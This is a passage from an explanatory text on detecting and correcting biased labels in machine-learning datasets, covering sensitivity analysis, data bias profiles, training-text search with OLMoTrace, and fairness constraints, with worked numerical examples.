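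A bank has more freedom to experiment. In the earlier example, a loan officer turned down 50 of 100 applicants, and 25 of those 50 would have repaid. If the bank lent to 385 randomly chosen applicants of the kind it turns down, it would learn their repayment rate to within 5 percentage points and have about 190 defaults. It could spread the cost by accepting one in twenty such applicants and giving each result more weight, but one unusual borrower would then count as much as twenty. Rateike and colleagues warn that such weighting can make learning unstable when the chance of acceptance is small.

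### How wrong would the records have to be?

If researchers can't measure the truth again, they can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how much distortion would overturn a conclusion. They choose a limit, such as at most 5 percent of labels being wrong, and calculate the highest and lowest values of the quantity of interest that are consistent with the records and that limit.

Suppose a hiring model screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. The records list 100 applicants in each group as suitable, and the model accepts 80 of them, so it appears to miss 20 percent of suitable applicants in both groups. If 5 percent of the labels could be wrong, up to 50 applicants in each group could be mislabeled. If 50 of the rejected applicants in group B were recorded as unsuitable but were actually suitable, the model missed 70 of 150 suitable applicants, or 47 percent. If the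 20 rejected applicants in group A who were recorded as suitable were actually unsuitable, it missed none. The true gap between the groups could therefore be as large as 47 points, even though the records show no gap. A 5 percent error rate can have such a large effect because only 100 applicants in each group are recorded as suitable, and 50 wrong labels is half that number.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated this calculation and applied it to 14 datasets commonly used to test fairness. They considered three kinds of distortion. Labels may differ from the outcome that matters, some people may be missing from the data, and the organisation's other policies may affect the outcome, as when a bank charges some borrowers higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. Every dataset based on a real decision had at least one of these problems,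 and about 60 percent had all three.

Researchers trained a model to have equal error rates across groups on the Adult dataset, which uses American census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then allowed for up to 5 percent wrong labels and 5 percent missing people. With that much distortion, the gap in error rates could be as large as the scale allows, so the original result could not rule out any degree of unfairness. The most robust measure was demographic parity, which compares how often a model accepts people from each group. It doesn't use the recorded outcome, so wrong labels distort it less, but it also can't show whether the model accepted the right people.

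These are worst cases, and the true distortion may be much milder. Extra assumptions narrow the range, but they can also create false confidence. Fawkes and colleagues illustrate this with COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending that records only the offences that came to light. Suppose everyone listed as reoffending did reoffend, and the reoffenders who weren't caught were a random selection within each group. A model would then miss the same share of caught reoffenders as of all reoffenders, so the records would give the right figure. This would no longer be true if police kept a closer watch on people the model rates as risky. Fawkes and colleagues advise running the analysis first with as few assumptions as possible, to see which ones the conclusion depends on.

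Sensitivity analysis needs no new measurements, but someone still has to judge whether 5 percent is a realistic limit. A random audit can provide a realistic one.

### Can a dataset reveal its own bias?

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, propose a "data bias profile" that anyone can compute from the suspect dataset alone, without an unbiased test set. This seems to conflict with the two-worlds argument, by which identical records cannot reveal which of two worlds produced them. The profile has three measures:

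| Possible problem | Measure |
|---|---|
| One group is under-represented | The difference between the two groups' shares of the data |
| Labels are biased against one group | How much worse a model separates positive from negative cases when that group is involved |
| Other facts reveal who belongs to which group | How well a model can predict group membership from those facts |

The measure of label bias works because random mislabelling blurs the line between positive and negative cases. Suppose 30 of 100 women are ill, and a model ranks a randomly chosen ill woman above a healthy one 90 percent of the time, an AUC of 0.90. Doctors then record 15 of the ill women, chosen at random, as healthy. The 85 women recorded as healthy now include 15 ill ones, whom the model cannot tell apart from the recorded cases. Against these records its AUC falls to

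(70/85) × 0.90 + (15/85) × 0.50 ≈ 0.83

If the AUC for men stays at 0.90, the difference of 0.07 suggests that the women's labels are faulty. The full measure averages this difference with a second one, which compares how well the model ranks each group's positive cases above the other group's negative cases.

Ceccon and colleagues tested the profile by adding bias to seven datasets. Each measure rose with the bias it was designed for and stayed roughly level otherwise, except that on COMPAS the label measure barely changed. They give no thresholds for how much bias is too much. Users of a real dataset also have no clean version to compare it with.

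A gap of 0.07 could also arise if the women's labels were accurate but their illness was harder to predict. The profile therefore indicates label bias only if we assume that both groups would be equally predictable with correct records. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data in which the groups really differ. The two-worlds argument still holds, because the assumption comes from outside the records. The first measure also needs outside knowledge, because identifying an under-represented group requires knowing its share of the population.

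The tests covered only labels changed at random. If doctors recorded every ill woman under 40 as healthy, a model given the patients' ages would learn the pattern and separate the recorded cases as well as before, so the measure might not rise. Guerdan and colleagues warn more generally that tests with artificial bias can create overconfidence if the real distortion works differently.

The same experiments show why label bias deserves attention. In one collection of chest X-rays, the shares of men's and women's conditions that a model detected differed by 1 percentage point. Removing every woman from the training data widened that gap to 6 points. Keeping the women but relabelling 20 percent of their positive X-rays as negative widened it to 9 points, and relabelling all their positive X-rays widened it to 48. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged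 groups to evaluate systems before using such data to train them.

### Searching the training text

Someone investigating a false claim by a language model can look for it in the training text. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, makes this possible for the institute's OLMo models, whose training text is public. It searches trillions of tokens for word-for-word matches with parts of the model's answer, selects the longer and rarer matches, and displays documents that contain them. A search takes seconds because the tool has already indexed the text.

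A match proves that the words were in the training text and lets a reader inspect their source. If a model described bixonimania and the search led to a paper thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, the reader would see that the claim was unreliable. The search could also show that a dozen documents rely on one invented source.

A match between a model's output and a training document does not prove that the model relied on that document, since it might have learned the claim from a paraphrase or produced the same words by chance. A model can also absorb a falsehood from many documents and state it in new words, so the lack of a match does not prove that it made the claim up. False sentences match as readily as true ones, so checking whether a claim is true takes independent evidence, such as the validated database behind the medical knowledge-graph screen. Most developers do not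 publish their training text, so outsiders cannot search it for matches.

### Which correction fits the error?

If suitable applicants from one group are missing from a company's files, reweighting is the simplest correction, but the company has to know what share is missing, and the suitable applicants who remain have to be typical of all those in the group. The company might infer the missing share from another group, assuming both have the same proportion of suitable people.

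That comparison can fail if two distortions cancel. *Recovering from Biased Data*, by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl, describes such a case, which we can illustrate with 400 applicants, 100 of them suitable. A manager marks 50 of the suitable applicants as unsuitable, and 200 of the 300 unsuitable ones never enter the files. The files now hold 50 people marked suitable and 150 marked unsuitable, so 25 percent appear suitable, the same as the true share. Reweighting to reach 25 percent would change nothing. But half of the suitable applicants are still mislabeled, and a model would make the same number of recorded errors on this group whether it accepted or rejected them all.

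Blum and Stangl show that a fairness constraint can do better. They favour equal opportunity, which requires a model to accept the same share of recorded positives from each group. Suppose 800 applicants come from group A and 200 from group B. Half of each group have strong applications. Of these applicants, 80 percent are suitable, compared with 20 percent of those with weak applications. A manager judges group A correctly but marks half of the suitable people in group B as unsuitable.

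| Rule | Errors according to the records | True errors | Recorded suitable people accepted (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applications from A, reject all of B | 210 | 260 | 80%, 0% |
| Accept strong applications from both groups | 230 | 200 | 80%, 80% |
| Reject everyone | 450 | 500 | 0%, 0% |

Without the constraint, the model with the fewest recorded errors would reject everyone in group B. The constraint forbids this unless the model also rejects everyone in group A, which would cause far too many errors. The constrained model therefore accepts strong applications from both groups. It makes 20 more errors on the records than the unconstrained model, but 60 fewer in reality. The constraint works on the biased records because the manager mislabelled suitable people at random, so those still marked suitable are typical of those who were mislabelled.

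Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited data, the constraint recovers the best rule however many suitable people are mislabelled in this way, as long as some are not. They assume that group B makes up at most a third of the population, and that the best rule errs less than a quarter of the time, accepts the same share of both groups and is equally accurate for both. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to other kinds of data and models, but the best rule must still satisfy the fairness constraint.

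If the manager's records were accurate and group B had fewer suitable applicants, the constraint would do harm. Accepting strong applications from group B would produce 70 errors among its 200 members, compared with 50 from rejecting them all. The records are the same whether or not they are accurate, so we cannot tell from them whether to apply the constraint.

Choosing the wrong correction can be worse than making none, even when the records really are faulty. If doctors miss a share a of ill patients and record a share b of healthy ones as ill, the true share of ill patients is

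true share = (recorded share − b) / (1 − a − b)

Suppose that 30 of 100 similar patients are ill. Doctors record all 30 correctly but also record 20 percent of the healthy patients as ill, so the records show 44 ill patients. The clinic treats a group like this only if more than half of its patients are ill.

| Correction the clinic applies | Estimated number ill | Decision | Patients treated wrongly or wrongly left untreated |
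|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | Treat nobody | 30 |
| For doctors missing 30% of ill patients | 63 | Treat everyone | 70 |
| For doctors recording 20% of healthy patients as ill | 30 | Treat nobody | 30 |

A clinic that had read about missed diagnoses elsewhere might well choose the second correction, which would more than double its errors. A random audit of 385 such patients could prevent this, because it would find about 54 healthy people whom doctors had recorded as ill and no ill people whom they had missed. But if the audit's test also wrongly identified those healthy people as ill, the 44 percent figure would look correct.
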